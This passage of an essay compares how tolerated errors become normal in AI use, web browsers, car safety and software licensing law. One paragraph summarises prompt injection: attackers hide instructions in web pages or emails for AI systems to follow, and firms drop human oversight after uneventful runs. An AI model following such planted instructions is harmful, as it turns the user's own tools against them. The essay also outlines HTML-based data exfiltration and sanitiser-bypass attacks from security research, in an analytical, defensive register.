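This market avoids settling for low reliability only because customers notice fabrications and can leave. In Hila's model, the people who delegate often miss errors, and in Burnat and Davidson's, leaving is expensive. Each of the three models could be right about a different use of AI. Someone whose AI agent orders the wrong shoes will find out when the parcel arrives, and can try another agent next time. A firm may never learn that a summary left out an important exception, especially if nobody there reads the original documents any more.

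### When nothing goes wrong

People's idea of an acceptable risk can also shift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how this happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In her sense, deviance becomes normal when an organisation's firm rules gradually come to seem like suggestions. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that officials knew about a problem with the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, but repeatedly approved flights anyway. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

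*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, December 2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to language models. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI system to read and follow. Companies let such systems take consequential actions even though the models don't follow instructions consistently. Usually nothing bad happens, so the companies become less careful or drop human oversight altogether. Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

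A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk of disaster had been 12% per flight, NASA would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of completing the first 24 safely. An AI agent that caused a disaster on 1% of its tasks would have about the same chance of completing 300 in a row without one. These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which it won't if an attacker waits until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

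Relaxing a rule can also be sensible. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of notes on safety science, points out that written procedures for complex systems are always incomplete, so the people doing the work must sometimes depart from them. A company that stops requiring a manager to approve every action by an agent may have learned that the managers never caught anything, or it may have got used to the risk. One way to tell is to check whether the company counted the problems managers caught before it dropped the requirement.

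Vaughan's case gives only limited support for lock-in. After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the faulty joint, so a disaster too large to ignore ended its tolerance of that flaw. Most AI errors are too small and scattered to force such a change. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

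### The case for accepting errors

The economist Joshua Gans gives reasons to think that people may tolerate too few errors. In the model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a well-informed user relies on AI for a task whenever the expected error is small enough for the stakes. An AI system could avoid fabrication entirely by refusing every difficult question, but people would then get little use from it, so the best rate of fabrication is usually above zero.

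Users can't see which tasks are safe. Gans compares an AI system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A person who will accept an average of no more than 6 metres rightly refuses to cross, even though the short spans would have been safe. If they could see the supports, they would use only the short spans.

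People can therefore get stuck avoiding AI as well as trusting it. Someone who gave up on chatbots for legal research in 2023 won't notice if the chatbots become good at it, because that person no longer tries them. Gans points out that users can keep missing improvements in areas they have learned to avoid, much as the office that dropped its second reader stopped noticing errors.

The bridge also shows how a vendor might neglect the errors that matter most to users. Suppose an engineer can add one support. Placing it in the middle of the long span cuts the average span a walker experiences from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while placing it in the middle of the short span cuts that average only to 6.6. The simple average of the spans falls from 5 metres to 3.3 either way. If buyers compare AI systems by scores that work like the simple average, a vendor gains as much from improving what its system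 already does well as from fixing its worst weaknesses. Whether real benchmarks have this fault depends on which tasks they include, and Gans's model doesn't measure that.

Gans has also defended releasing AI early. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) concluded in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually while it learns about the risks. Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this conclusion depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover the harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption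 to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before release.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system brings benefits worth 1 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing damage worth 3 a year. Releasing it to everyone loses 0.2 on average in the first year (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). By the end of that year, everybody knows whether the system does the damage. If it does, the regulator withdraws it and the second year is worth nothing; otherwise, the system brings in another 1. The second year is therefore worth 0.6 on average. The expected total over both years is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so early release is the right choice despite the expected loss in the first year.

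If nobody can withdraw the system, the second year also loses 0.2 on average, so early release loses 0.4 in total. Irreversibility is a reason for caution even when damage is less likely. With a 30% chance of damage, full release is worth 0.2 over the two years. Starting with about 58% of users, the share given by the formula in Gans's model, and expanding only if no damage appeared would be worth 0.3.

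In this model of how harm is discovered, the only remedy is to use the system less. Early release would make AI more reliable only if vendors also fixed what users discover. Some surely do, but the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model has little reason to when its customers can't leave.

The argument for early release is therefore weakest where early norms are likely to lock in, as they may in a firm's staffing or in legislation. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) expected some of AI's unintended consequences to be hard to reverse, and recommended small-scale experiments while people could still limit the damage. For the invented office, that could mean trying the tool in one department and keeping the second reader there until the office knows how many errors the reader catches.

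## Web browsers that accept broken and unencrypted pages

In the 1990s, browser makers chose to display web pages with errors in their code, and most popular websites still contained such errors in 2022. Browser makers also accepted unencrypted pages, but between 2015 and about 2020 the share of pages that Google's Chrome browser loaded over an encrypted connection rose from less than half to at least 95%. Many of the same companies and websites were involved in both cases, so comparing the two cases may help explain why only some early tolerance lasts.

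### Postel's advice and the forgiving browser

Engineers were advising each other to tolerate errors before the web existed. In January 1980 the computer scientist Jon Postel published a specification of the Internet Protocol, the rules by which computers send each other packets of data. As Thomson and Schinazi point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), Postel expected programmers to differ in how they interpreted the rules. He therefore recommended that software be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". A program that follows this principle keeps strictly to the rules when it sends messages, but tries to process faulty messages from others. This suited a young network, which needed rules that people could start using far more than it needed perfect ones.

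Early browsers accepted faulty HTML, the code in which people write web pages. HTML uses tags to format text, such as `<b>` to start bold text and `</b>` to end it. An author who forgets a tag or closes two tags in the wrong order still gets a page. Dive Into HTML5's *How Did We Get Here?*, an online history of the language, cites estimates that over 99% of pages contain at least one error. Browsers don't display an error message, so nobody fixes the errors.

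*HTML Violations and Where to Find Them* (Hantke and Stock, 2022) gives an example from a real website. The site's author was writing a menu of countries and typed the opening tag below. The rest of the line is a plausible completion.

```html
<option value='Cote d'Ivoire'>Côte d'Ivoire</option>
```

The value between the quotation marks is what the browser sends to the website when a visitor picks this country. Here the apostrophe in "d'Ivoire" ends the value too early. A forgiving browser takes "Cote d" as the value, ignores the leftover letters, and displays the country's name correctly. The error then spreads in four steps:

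1. The author looks at the menu in a forgiving browser, sees nothing wrong, and publishes the page.
2. A visitor opens it in a stricter browser and gets an error message instead of a form.
3. The visitor knows that the page works in the other browser, concludes that the strict one is broken, and switches.
4. The maker of the strict browser starts accepting the error too, and authors lose one more chance to notice it.

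Meanwhile, the website receives "Cote d" as the visitor's country. The browser has hidden the mistake without correcting it.

Van Kesteren (2006) wrote in *On error handling* that people write pages to suit the browsers they have, whatever the specification says. Rival vendors therefore had to work out and copy how the market leader repaired faulty pages. Van Kesteren (2014) recalled that they mainly copied Internet Explorer at first, to win back market share.

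This is a case of increasing returns, since each faulty page makes an error-tolerant browser more useful, and each error-tolerant browser lets authors publish more faulty pages. Unlike a newly founded office in the invented example, which could buy the more accurate tool, a company that launches a browser today still has to display the faulty pages of the past thirty years because its users want to read them. Comparing newcomers with established firms can reveal lock-in inside a single firm, but it would miss lock-in that also affects the newcomers.

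### XHTML and the fatal error

In May 1997 the working group designing XML, a general-purpose language for structured documents, voted 7–4 to make certain errors fatal, requiring programs to stop at the first one. W3C's *DraconianErrorHandling* recounts the dispute. Tim Bray, who supported the rule, called the browsers' approach a "race-to-the-bottom". James Clark, the group's technical lead, thought users should decide what to do with faulty data, and planned to keep giving them that choice even if the standard forbade it.

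The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which then set the standards for HTML, hoped to clean up the web by rewriting HTML according to XML's rules. It published a draft of the new language, XHTML, in December 1998. A browser that found an error in an XHTML page had to display an error message instead of the page.

However, the first version of XHTML let authors label their pages as ordinary HTML, and browsers use that label to decide how to read a page. Thousands of developers adopted the new style of code but kept the old label, so browsers went on repairing their mistakes. The W3C removed this option in version 1.1, in May 2001. O'Reilly's *Everything You Know About XHTML Is Wrong* estimates that billions of pages are declared as version 1.0, but only a handful as 1.1. In 2009 the W3C announced that its XHTML 2 group would stop work at the end of the year, and moved resources to HTML5.

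People who took part disagreed about why XHTML failed. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wrote in 2006 that the public had not moved "largely because the browsers didn't complain" (quoted in *Reinventing HTML*). *Why Tim Berners-Lee is Wrong* replies that the W3C had neglected HTML since 1999 and that XHTML made nothing new possible. Page authors therefore had little to gain from switching, and any typing mistake could take their page down. Håkon Wium Lie of the browser company Opera blamed the fatal errors, arguing that they punish users and reward whoever breaks the standard (Lie, 2008). Willison (2008) quoted a game-theory version of this argument, that strictness is an unstable equilibrium because it lasts only until one popular program begins accepting errors.

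News feeds such as RSS, which programs use to collect headlines from many sites, offer a partial test of these explanations because they were based on XML and did not have to keep old HTML pages working. Yet van Kesteren (2005) reported that treating mistakes as fatal errors had run into trouble there too. Ordinary mistakes and competition between programs may therefore be enough to make a strict rule fail, even where software was not lenient before. Van Kesteren contrasted feeds with CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, which succeeded with exact rules for skipping mistakes.

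### A standard for repairing errors

On 4 June 2004 Ian Hickson, then at Opera, announced a group of browser makers who would extend HTML themselves. According to Lawson's *Ten years of WHATWG*, the group planned from the start to specify how browsers should handle errors. The result was HTML5, whose rules cover all documents, "whether they are syntactically correct or not" (W3C draft, 2011). The faulty menu is still an error, but a browser that recovers from it must do so in the prescribed way. The rules also permit a browser to give up at the first error, though Leanpub's *The HTML parser* notes that none does.

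W3C's *Why HTML 5 Specification Matters?* describes a bug involving a page with one table wrongly nested inside another. The older HTML 4.01 standard had no precise rule for recovering from this error, so each browser maker had to invent one. HTML5 specified the repair, and the engineer working on the bug followed it.

Readers of that article objected that authors would never learn from mistakes they couldn't see. One asked why anybody would bother to write correct code if the standard defined how to display incorrect code. Others suggested marking faulty pages with a small icon or a red bar, or making errors fatal only in pages written in the new version of HTML. The last option would have spared old pages, but it needed every major browser maker to enforce the rule and authors to choose the new version, which XHTML had failed to achieve.

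### How much broken code remains

Hantke and Stock studied whether the web still needed browsers that accept broken pages. They selected domains that had been in the top 50,000 in every edition of a popularity ranking, and found usable archived pages for 23,983 of them. They checked 14.7 million pages, up to 100 per domain in each year from 2015 to 2022, for types of error that earlier work had linked to attacks.

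| Type of error | Domains affected, 2015 | Domains affected, 2022 | What an attacker might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 74% | 68% | |
| Filter bypass | 52% | 43% | Get code past a filter that blocks suspicious text |
| Data manipulation | 47% | 44% | Change a page's contents or behaviour |
| Formatting | 42% | 33% | Turn harmless-looking text into working code |
| Data exfiltration | 5% | 4% | Send private text to the attacker's server |

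These attacks require a way to insert text into the page, such as a comment box. The attacker might insert an image whose web address has an opening quotation mark but no closing one. The browser accepts the error, treats everything up to the next quotation mark on the page as part of the address, and requests that address from the attacker's server. If the visitor's private messages appear between the two quotation marks, the attacker receives them.

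A more elaborate attack targets sanitisers, programs that remove dangerous code from text before a website displays it. The attacker writes faulty HTML that the sanitiser classes as harmless. When the browser repairs the sanitiser's output, it rearranges the text and hidden code runs. Such attacks have worked against several sanitisers, including one for Google Search. Hantke and Stock found no attacks among the errors they examined by hand, nearly all of which were typing mistakes or misunderstandings of the rules.

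The 68% figure probably overstates how many popular sites break the official rules, because a single faulty page is enough for a domain to count. Hantke and Stock also treated a missing "head" tag as a violation, although the HTML standard makes that tag optional. On the other hand, they ignored errors with no known security risk. Meiert, who checks the home pages of 200 of the most visited websites each year for errors of any kind, found one page without errors in 2024 and none in 2025.

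In Hantke and Stock's data, the share of domains with violations fell by about 0.85 percentage points a year. At that rate, reaching zero would take another 80 years. They calculated that simple automatic corrections could cut the 2022 figure from 68% to 37%. But a program that corrects the faulty menu by copying the browser's repair would produce valid code that still sends "Cote d" to the website, so the customer's address would be wrong.

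They recommend phasing out the tolerance. Developers would first see warnings in their testing tools and could choose strict treatment for their own sites. Browsers would then reject the rarest errors by default, adding others as they became rare enough. Sites could still opt out.

### When a fault becomes a requirement

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi explain how one program's error can become a problem for everyone. They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of the Internet's protocols. One of their examples concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Some servers dropped the connection whenever a browser's opening message ended with an empty field, which the rules allowed. These servers were so common that browser makers had to rearrange their messages to avoid the bug. A new browser written from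 the official specification alone would have failed on part of the web.

Thomson and Schinazi argue that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs reject errors, a new program's faults show up at once and its developers have to fix them. If most accept errors, faulty new programs work anyway, and later programs must accept their faults as well. Arthur's island drivers face the same kind of choice. Thomson and Schinazi consider tolerance most dangerous in a protocol's early years, because later programs will have to work with whatever the first ones did.

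They propose three remedies:

- Maintenance: engineers report faults to each other, fix them, and update the specification when it turns out to be ambiguous.
- "Virtuous intolerance": programs stop at an error and send a clear message to whoever can correct it. Enough programs must do this for a new faulty one to encounter them early.
- Exclusion: programs that won't or can't change lose their connection, ideally after a migration period. If too many refuse, the network may split, which could do more harm than the original fault.

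All three depend on people being able to update the software. The Internet Architecture Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice suited every situation.

One of their own examples shows what can happen when operators don't want to follow a strict rule. Networks use a protocol called BGP to exchange information about available routes. Its specification required a network to reset its connection with a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. Many operators ignored this and, for instance, just treated the affected route as withdrawn. The standard was eventually revised to include precise rules based on what networks were already doing, much as HTML5 had done with browsers.

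### How the web became encrypted

When a page travels over HTTP, the web's original protocol, someone on the same network can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the connection. A website that uses HTTPS needs a certificate, issued by an organisation that browsers trust, to prove that it controls its domain name.

In 2015 unencrypted pages, like pages with faulty HTML, were normal. Chrome used HTTPS for 30–45% of page loads that year and for 95–99% by around 2020, depending on the operating system (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). After that, the share largely stopped rising.

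Chrome's early warning for unencrypted pages was a "Not Secure" label beside the address. Members of the Chrome team considered this the strongest warning they could give without spoiling the web for users while so many pages were unencrypted. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, also acknowledge that people can easily overlook the label and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. They add that some unencrypted connections redirect to an encrypted page so quickly that no label appears.

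In 2022 Google added an optional setting to Chrome that tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, warns the user before connecting. Google planned to turn it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's enhanced protection. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that the setting was on by default for everyone. Users can still continue past the warning or turn the setting off.

Too many warnings could have led users to ignore them, but by this time few unencrypted sites were left to warn about. In an earlier trial, Thompson and colleagues found that the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly.

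Thompson and colleagues' figures also suggest that HTTPS use depended on how easy it was to comply. A public website can get a certificate easily and for free. A printer's settings page or a company's internal site can't, because many private networks use the same addresses and no outside organisation can confirm who owns one. On Linux, 84% of all page loads used HTTPS, compared with nearly 97% when private sites were excluded. On Windows, the figures were 95% and 98%. The new default doesn't warn about private sites, which are also harder to attack from outside.

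Cost doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them, encrypting their pages wasn't especially hard, but nobody had got round to it. They are like the office that would gain by switching tools but has never done the calculation. A browser warning gives these companies a reason to switch.

Google's figures can't separate the effects of warnings, free certificates and new defaults, because these changes overlapped and there was no comparison group without them. But the figures show that serving unencrypted pages could become rare within about five years, even though it had been normal since the web began.

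### Why one kind of tolerance lasted

In the 1990s no browser maker was powerful enough to reject faulty pages alone. Google has much more power today, and it uses that power to enforce encryption standards. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 it intends to stop trusting certificate issuers' keys of a type called P-256, which gave some issuers just over three months' notice. Chrome will show a full-page warning on websites that still depend on those keys. Google could probably force web authors to correct some of their HTML too, yet it still displays their faulty pages, so enforcement power alone can't explain why it is stricter about encryption.

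Encrypting a site was also easier than correcting its HTML. The owner of a public site could get a free certificate and protect the whole site, perhaps after changing some links. Correcting HTML means finding the errors page by page, and fixing some of them takes human judgement. A program can add a missing space, but it can't determine which of two overlapping forms the author meant to keep.

Browsers can upgrade old pages automatically in both cases, but encryption requires the website to change first. Chrome can try HTTPS even when someone follows an old HTTP link, but it can't encrypt a connection to a server that doesn't support it. Browsers can repair broken HTML themselves each time they load a page, even if its author abandoned it in 1998. This made tolerance much less of a burden for readers, which removed most of the pressure on authors to fix their pages.

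AI errors differ in the same way. If a model leaves a bracket out of a data file, a program can often put it back, so little is lost if models keep making that mistake. But a program can't correct a fabricated fact without looking it up. If fabricated facts are accepted, everyone who relies on them has to check them, and warning readers doesn't fix the model that produced them.

The main purpose of standardised error recovery was to make the same page work in every browser, and it was a sound way to do that. Thomson and Schinazi criticise vague tolerance of errors, but they distinguish it from precise rules for handling them, and they cite HTML as a case where flexibility may help people who aren't experts. Standardised error recovery did not teach people to write correct HTML. It is unclear whether it made them more careless, because Hantke and Stock's data begin in 2015, years after browser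 makers had drafted the rules.

Liebowitz and Margolis count path dependence as a remediable error only if someone could profitably undo it, and most of this tolerance therefore probably doesn't qualify. If browsers had rejected every page with a violation in 2022, they would have broken pages on about two thirds of popular domains, mostly over harmless slips. The case for blocking rare and dangerous errors is much stronger. In 2017 the makers of Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, blocked web addresses with a combination of characters typical of the image attack. By 2022 only 0.76% of the domains that Hantke and Stock checked still had such an address, but neither Firefox nor Safari had adopted the block.

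## Responsibility for defects in cars and in software

Browser makers could repair a faulty web page before its reader noticed, but nobody can repair a car door in time once it has burst open in a crash, or a software pricing error once the bid has won a building contract. For decades, American law left buyers to bear most of the cost of such defects. Carmakers lost much of this protection in the 1960s. Software makers still have most of it in the United States, but in the European Union they will lose part of it for products they put on the market after 9 December 2026.

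### When drivers took the blame

Before the 1960s, American carmakers, police forces and safety campaigners mostly blamed crashes on drivers. Their remedies were driving lessons, traffic laws and better roads, and the falling death rate seemed to support this approach. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 21.02 in 1923 to 4.92 in 1961, before the federal government set safety standards for new cars.

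Researchers changed the argument by studying what injured people once a crash had begun. In the 1950s a project at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on thousands of crashes. Many people died because a door opened and they were thrown out, or because they hit the steering column or dashboard. Engineers called the collision between the occupant and the car the second collision. A driver might be entirely to blame for leaving the road, yet a stronger door lock could have saved the passenger, and only the carmaker could fit one to every car.

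Carmakers had some reason to doubt that customers would pay for safety features. In 1956 Ford advertised a package of them, including stronger door latches and optional lap belts, and Chevrolet outsold Ford. The industry concluded that safety didn't sell, although Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before.

The courts were divided. In 1960 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled for Helen Henningsen, whose new Plymouth veered into a wall ten days after delivery when the steering failed. The manufacturer, Chrysler, relied on a standard warranty that promised only to replace defective parts. Nearly all American carmakers used the same wording, so a buyer who disliked it had almost no alternative, which was one reason the court refused to enforce it. But in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that carmakers had no duty to design cars in which people could survive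 a crash, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose.

By then the death rate was rising again, and it reached 5.50 per 100 million miles in 1966. Deaths rose by 40% in five years, from 36,285 to 50,894. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety measures they already knew about. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The Senate passed its version of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 371 to 0, and President Johnson signed the Act that September.

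The Act required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles, and required carmakers that discovered a safety defect to notify owners. From 1974, carmakers also had to repair such defects free of charge. Meeting the standards did not protect a carmaker from being sued. In 1968 another federal appeals court rejected the reasoning in *Evans*, and other courts later did the same.

### How much of the fall in deaths came from the standards

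In 2024 the U.S. road death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles driven, 78% lower than in 1966. At the 1966 rate, about 181,000 people would have died that year instead of 39,254. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated rate of 1.10 for 2025.

The rate fell by an average of 3.1% a year between 1923 and 1966, before the Act, and by 2.6% a year between 1966 and 2024. Roads, medicine, and the age and habits of drivers changed throughout both periods, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the later decline the standards caused.

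Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, worked from crash records instead. Kahane combined the results of earlier comparisons between vehicles built just before and just after each safety feature was introduced. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards and published the study, had made those comparisons. For example, if 1,000 drivers of 1960 cars died in head-on collisions with other vehicles while not wearing seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510. Kahane applied this method to the actual deaths in each year, allowing for the features each vehicle had, and attributed the rest of the fall in the death rate to factors other than these features.

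| Index for occupants of cars and light trucks | 1960 | 1983 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that depends on the vehicle and its belts | 100 | 87 | 44 |
| Risk that depends on everything else | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Deaths per mile (the two combined) | 100 | 44 | 19 |

Vehicle technology and other factors contributed about equally to the improvement over the whole period, but in the first two decades nearly all of it came from other factors. Much of that early improvement came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, new interstate highways opened and, towards the end, the speed limit fell. The standards applied only to new vehicles, and older ones stayed on the road for years. After 1983, most of the improvement came from vehicle technology.

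Even then, carmakers were not responsible for all of the fall in the vehicle index. Its only sudden drop came between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. The earlier laws did not bring their full benefit until this second set, aimed at users, was passed.

Kahane's figures also include features that carmakers fitted voluntarily. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute 63% of the benefits of safety features between 1968 and 2019 to those that carmakers added because federal standards required them. Applying that share to Kahane's half suggests that the standards account for very roughly a third of the fall in the death rate. This is only an order of magnitude, because the 63% covers injuries and damage as well as deaths, and a slightly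 different period.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with $17.3 trillion of benefits, but $6.4 trillion of that comes from features that Simons and colleagues count as voluntary. Carmakers may have fitted some of these features partly because they expected a rule. Publicity may have mattered more for others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars and publishes the results, attributes safer designs both to federal standards and to ratings that let customers compare cars.

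NHTSA estimates that the features its standards required cost $586 billion over the 52 years, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They saved about $2.3 trillion in medical bills, lost work, damage and similar costs, or nearly $4 for every dollar spent. The ratio rises to almost 19 to 1 when the estimate includes a value for life and health. NHTSA was assessing its own rules, but unless its estimates are badly wrong, the required features as a whole were worth the money.

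### Software without promises

Companies that sold boxed software in the 1980s commonly enclosed a licence that the customer was supposed to accept by breaking the plastic wrapper. A typical "shrinkwrap" licence made no promise that the program would work properly and limited any compensation to the price paid. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, generally allows a seller to limit its liability for further losses that a defect causes the buyer. Under the code, such a limit is presumed unfair if a consumer product injures someone, but not if a business loses money.

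Courts did not accept these licences at once. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one against Step-Saver, a company that ordered software by telephone and resold it as part of computer systems. The court held that the parties had made their contract before the box arrived, so the licence inside was a proposal to change the contract, which Step-Saver had never agreed to.

Another appeals court took the opposite view in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a national telephone directory, which it sold on CD-ROM to private users for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version, whose licence prohibited commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The court held that the licence bound him because the box mentioned it and he could have returned the software for a refund after reading the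 terms. It also reasoned that if ProCD couldn't enforce the restriction, the company would have to stop offering private users a lower price.

The court's reasoning in the ProCD case covered every term in the licence, including the disclaimers, even though the case wasn't about who should pay for defects and ProCD's software had none. In a 1997 case about a mail-order computer, the same court wrote that "competent adults are bound by such documents, read or unread".

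### A hospital bid that was $1.95 million too low

M.A. Mortenson, a construction company with offices across the United States, used Timberline Software's Bid Analysis program to calculate bids for building projects. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a new version. That December, it used the program to prepare a bid for work at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the job, then discovered that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

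The Supreme Court of Washington's *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) describes what came to light after Mortenson sued. An internal Timberline memo, dated seven weeks before Mortenson's order, reported a bug that appeared when four conditions were met and concluded that it did "not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had apparently met the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a corrected version. Its lead programmer acknowledged that meeting the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

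No court decided whether the bug caused the low bid. Timberline's licence capped its liability to a customer at the licence fee, whether the claim was for negligence, breach of warranty or anything else. Timberline argued that this cap decided the case even if everything Mortenson alleged was true, and three courts in succession agreed.

Mortenson argued mainly that it had never seen the licence and that its contract was the purchase order Timberline's dealer had signed. The Supreme Court of Washington replied that the purchase order left too much open to be the whole agreement, including how many hours of support Mortenson would get. Following *ProCD*, the court held that the parties had made their contract in layers. Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the program, whether or not anyone had read the terms, which were printed on every pouch of disks and inside the manuals.

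Mortenson also argued that enforcing the limit was unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, because Timberline had kept quiet about a known fault. The court answered that a clause must be judged as of the day the contract was made, so a defect discovered later can't make it unfair, "especially involving an innovative product such as software". This reasoning gives the memo no weight, although Timberline knew about the bug before the sale and only the customer discovered it afterwards. The reference to innovation is also odd, since Mortenson had been using Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990. The opinion doesn't explain how to tell when a product is no longer new, which a court needs to know if it excuses defects because of newness.

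Justice Sanders dissented, accusing the majority of "blind deference to software manufacturers' preferred method of conducting business". He argued that the dealer completed the contract when it signed the purchase order, as in *Step-Saver*, and that a trial court should have determined whether Mortenson ever agreed to the change. A seller that considers a term essential can refuse to ship until the buyer accepts it.

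### What an industry's custom can prove

Industry custom helped Timberline in two ways. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, an agreement includes whatever the usual practice of the trade implies. Timberline presented extensive evidence that software companies everywhere used such licences, and Mortenson presented none to the contrary. The court therefore took the "unquestioned use of such license agreements throughout the software industry" as a further sign that the licence was part of the deal. It also called the limit on compensation "otherwise standard" when explaining why the limit wasn't unfair.

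The trial judge had been more candid about the effect of time, saying in 1997 that he might have ruled differently if the case had arisen in 1985. This is unusually direct evidence of a self-reinforcing norm, since it suggests that the same clause and loss could have produced a different result before the practice had spread. But it is only one remark, and custom wasn't all that had changed. *ProCD* had been decided the year before, and Mortenson had its own history of buying licensed software from Timberline. *ProCD* fits the pattern too, because each decision gave the next court another precedent, and by 2000 the Washington court could cite three in favour of such licences.

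In a much older case, a court refused to let an industry set its own standard. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the tugs could have sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater on the way, but they had missed the weather forecasts because they had no working radio. The owner had not supplied radios, and the ones the crews had brought were broken.

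The trial judge thought nearly all coastal tugs already had radios. The appeals court found that only one company provided them, but it held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable and would have given warning of the storm. Judge Learned Hand wrote, in a passage reprinted in the economist Jim Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

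Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case. As he noted, it was enough that there was no custom of sailing without radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't. American courts have nevertheless followed the broader principle in negligence cases ever since.

The two decisions are legally consistent, because Hand was deciding how careful a tug owner had to be and the Washington court was deciding what two companies had agreed. Carelessness doesn't become acceptable just because every firm in an industry is careless. But if every firm also disclaims liability for carelessness, and courts treat the disclaimer as part of every sale, a customer may never get to argue that the firm should have been more careful. In 1955 the US Supreme Court barred tug owners from using towing contracts to escape liability for their own negligence. Software companies that sell to businesses have faced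 no such general ban.

The Henningsen case went furthest in the other direction. Like Timberline's licence, Chrysler's warranty was standard across its industry, but the New Jersey court counted this against the warranty, as evidence that customers had no real choice. The results may differ more because of who was hurt. Helen Henningsen was injured in a family car, while Mortenson was a large company that had lost money and could have had a second person check its bids.

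### The case for disclaimers

Disclaimers made software cheaper, and there is a good argument that this left customers better off. Suppose a company sells 2,000 copies a year of an estimating program at $1,000 each, and once a year a fault costs some customer $2 million (the numbers are invented). If the company had to cover that loss, it would need to add $1,000 to the price of every copy. A builder of garden sheds, who could never lose more than a few thousand dollars to a bad estimate, would pay double to insure the builders of hospitals. With a disclaimer, the shed builder gets the program for $1,000, and the hospital builder can buy insurance or pay a second estimator.

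Hospital builders are also better placed to catch the error, because they know which bids are large and they see the error messages. If Timberline had been fully liable, Mortenson would have had less reason to stop after the nineteenth message.

The argument is even stronger for volunteers who write software and give it away, because they earn nothing from it and can't know who will use it or for what. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability, and few volunteers would publish anything without that protection.

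All of this applies best to faults that nobody knows about. Suppose the company in the example discovers the fault and could warn all 2,000 customers for $10 each. The warning would cost $20,000 and prevent a $2 million loss. A company liable for the loss will send it, but one that has disclaimed liability may decide that the fault doesn't appear to be a major problem. It might still send the warning to protect its reputation, but Timberline's memo became public only because a customer sued. A rule that enforced the disclaimer only for unknown faults would have kept most of the benefit of cheap software. Congress had imposed roughly this rule on carmakers when it required them to notify owners of safety defects.

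### Europe reverses the rule

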